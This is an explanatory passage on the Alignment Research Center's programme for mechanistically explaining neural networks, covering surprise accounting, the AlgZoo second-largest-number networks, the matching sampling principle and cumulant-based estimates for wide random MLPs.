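An explanation of the required kind may also be less enlightening than people hope. According to *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and an algorithm rather than a person would read it. When a commenter asked whether a compressed table of memorised facts would count as an explanation of a network's predictions, ARC answered that its explanations would contain many such facts, for instance that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

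### An explanation may exist and still be hard to find

Cryptography gives a reason to expect that some explanations are very hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Roughly, this means rewriting a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the new code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that if someone could rewrite a network's weights this way, the usual methods of analysing a network would be hopeless in the worst case.

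This doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture. Whoever obfuscated a circuit could provide the original and the random choices used to rewrite it. A verifier could repeat the rewriting, confirm that it produces the obfuscated circuit, and then check a reason that applies to the original. Short advice can therefore exist even though nobody who sees only the final circuit could find it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out Christiano's argument for why this might be computationally feasible. Suppose an explanation never has more adjustable numbers than the network it explains. For GPT-3, that could be up to 175 billion numbers, far too many for a person to read. But training finds 175 billion suitable weights, so a similar search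 might find the explanation. If training improves the network through small changes, each one should require only a small change to the explanation.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption about size is quite right. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities come from patterns that can involve 250 cells, so the explanation can be longer than the rules. But such a pattern causes a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance when the grid starts at random. Someone who uses as much computation to look for patterns as the simulation uses on random cells should therefore find it too. Christiano's revised conjecture is that explaining a network takes no more computation than finding and running it.

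Christiano describes this only as plausible, with neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample. It could be false if two different causes of the same behaviour were too hard to tell apart. One of his test cases uses prime numbers. If p is prime, then aᵖ − a is divisible by p for every whole number a. The number 561 also passes this test for every a, although it is not prime (it equals 3 × 11 × 17). It passes for a different reason, which better tests can detect. Christiano wants to know whether a general method could turn the weaker test into a better one without a mathematician's insight. If no such method exists even when both causes are fully visible, detecting anomalies in a model's reasoning would also be in doubt.

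David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, became sceptical of the programme and explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One obstacle is deciding which of a network's countless regularities to focus on when the resources for finding an explanation are limited. Matolcsi thinks that explaining anything interesting depends on solving this problem, and that nobody knows how. He makes a more basic complaint in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*. When he described the research to outsiders, they soon asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and he had no answer.

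### Counting surprise

ARC has since given that question a partial answer. It now treats an explanation of a network's performance as a *mechanistic estimate*, a figure deduced from the weights and not from a sample of runs. One way to judge such an estimate is *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The table shows how the surprise falls as someone notices more structure.

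| What the explanation notes | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last observation, one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always gives TRUE. The third row hardly improves the total by itself, but it makes the last step possible.

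For a trained network, ARC counts an explanation as a full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. This allows for luck in a search, because finding one candidate among 2⁴⁰ can account for 40 bits of surprise. Under this rule, a memorised table can also serve as an explanation if no other has a lower total surprise. In practice, it can be hard to say how many bits of optimisation a training run applied.

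The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, applies these ideas to networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The three best-studied networks receive a list of random numbers, one number at a time, and must output the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% | Full |
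| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with a larger network | Partial |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller. The hand-built network computes two internal values, max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁), and picks x₀ if the first is larger and x₁ if the second is. The trained network does nearly the same. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values vary across six regions of the input plane. In four regions, knowing whether a₀ or a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal, because the boundary between the two answers should be the line x₀ = x₁, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹.

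That small difference tilts the boundary by about half of 2⁻¹¹ radians in each of the two regions. The network is wrong for inputs between the tilted boundary and the correct one, which cover 2⁻¹¹ radians of the circle's 2π. The predicted error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Measuring the error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

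The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough size of four of them, 4 bits for the comparisons in the four regions, and 11 bits for each of two near-equalities. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, so it regards the network as fully understood.

Checking every region becomes infeasible in larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that this amounts to a full understanding.

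The network with 432 weights has 16 internal neurons, and ARC has worked out roughly what five of them do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest while leaving out one recent entry. These are useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. In the list 7, 9, 4, the maximum is 9, but without the 9 it is 7. ARC built a 22-neuron network on this idea but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own. ARC also has not turned its partial account into a good estimate of the 95.3%.

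Sampling is hard to beat because it takes so little computation. Running this network 10,000 times takes about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second, and typically gives the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to deduce the accuracy as precisely with the same amount of computation, and would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough.

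A later attempt by Keane appears to concern this network. Setting all but the two largest numbers in the list to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the other numbers cause its errors. Keane also found that one neuron compares each new number with the largest so far, but says this account of the network is incomplete. Keane's notes don't include the estimate that ARC asked for.

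### Matching random sampling

The challenge is one case of what ARC calls the *matching sampling principle*. For each design of network, there should be a single estimator that works for every setting of the weights, as long as it receives an explanation of those weights that is not much longer than the weights themselves. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
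- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves on average with that many runs.
- It is mechanistic.

This version is too easy to satisfy, because the "explanation" could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to give the average output in each of many randomly chosen contexts. The explanation is too short to list all those answers. A stronger version also requires that finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network.

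ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle. ARC's working rule is that an estimator may never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose the only known argument about a network gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust only for those hundred inputs, so its estimate would hardly change unless someone supplied a reason why the network outputs 1 elsewhere.

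Such caution makes ordinary averages harder to estimate, but a good explanation can make the probabilities of rare events much easier to estimate. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one in a million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each failure separately and multiply the three together.

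In May 2026, ARC published a case in which mechanistic estimates beat sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of networks made of plain neuron layers with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn, without ever running the network.

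For example, if the total arriving at a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a wide random network, each total is the sum of many weakly related values, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The method corrects for the remaining difference with *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with the averages and the covariances. All later cumulants are zero for an exact bell curve, so a few of them are enough for a good approximation.

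For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the running times for a squared error of about ε² grow as follows:

sampling: n²/ε²

cumulants: n/ε²

The proof of this advantage assumes that ε² is at most about 1/n² and that the neurons use polynomial functions. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, they often took longer to run because the team had not optimised them for real hardware.

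The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling with N runs is almost useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N. The new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using a similar amount of arithmetic.

However, a random network has no success to explain, and the method works because the network's weights are random. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the first few would then miss what makes the network succeed. Tracking all of them would take far too much computation, so the estimator would need advice about which ones matter. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, is a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

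One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured random distribution, so that they resemble the case ARC can already handle. ARC doubts that this works as it stands, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the useful structure would then be in the scrambled result. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. Networks that reuse the same weights at every step, such as the AlgZoo networks that find the second-largest number, remain unsolved even when the weights are random.

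*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it has to identify a network's structure and use that structure in an estimate. It says continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign for the programme.
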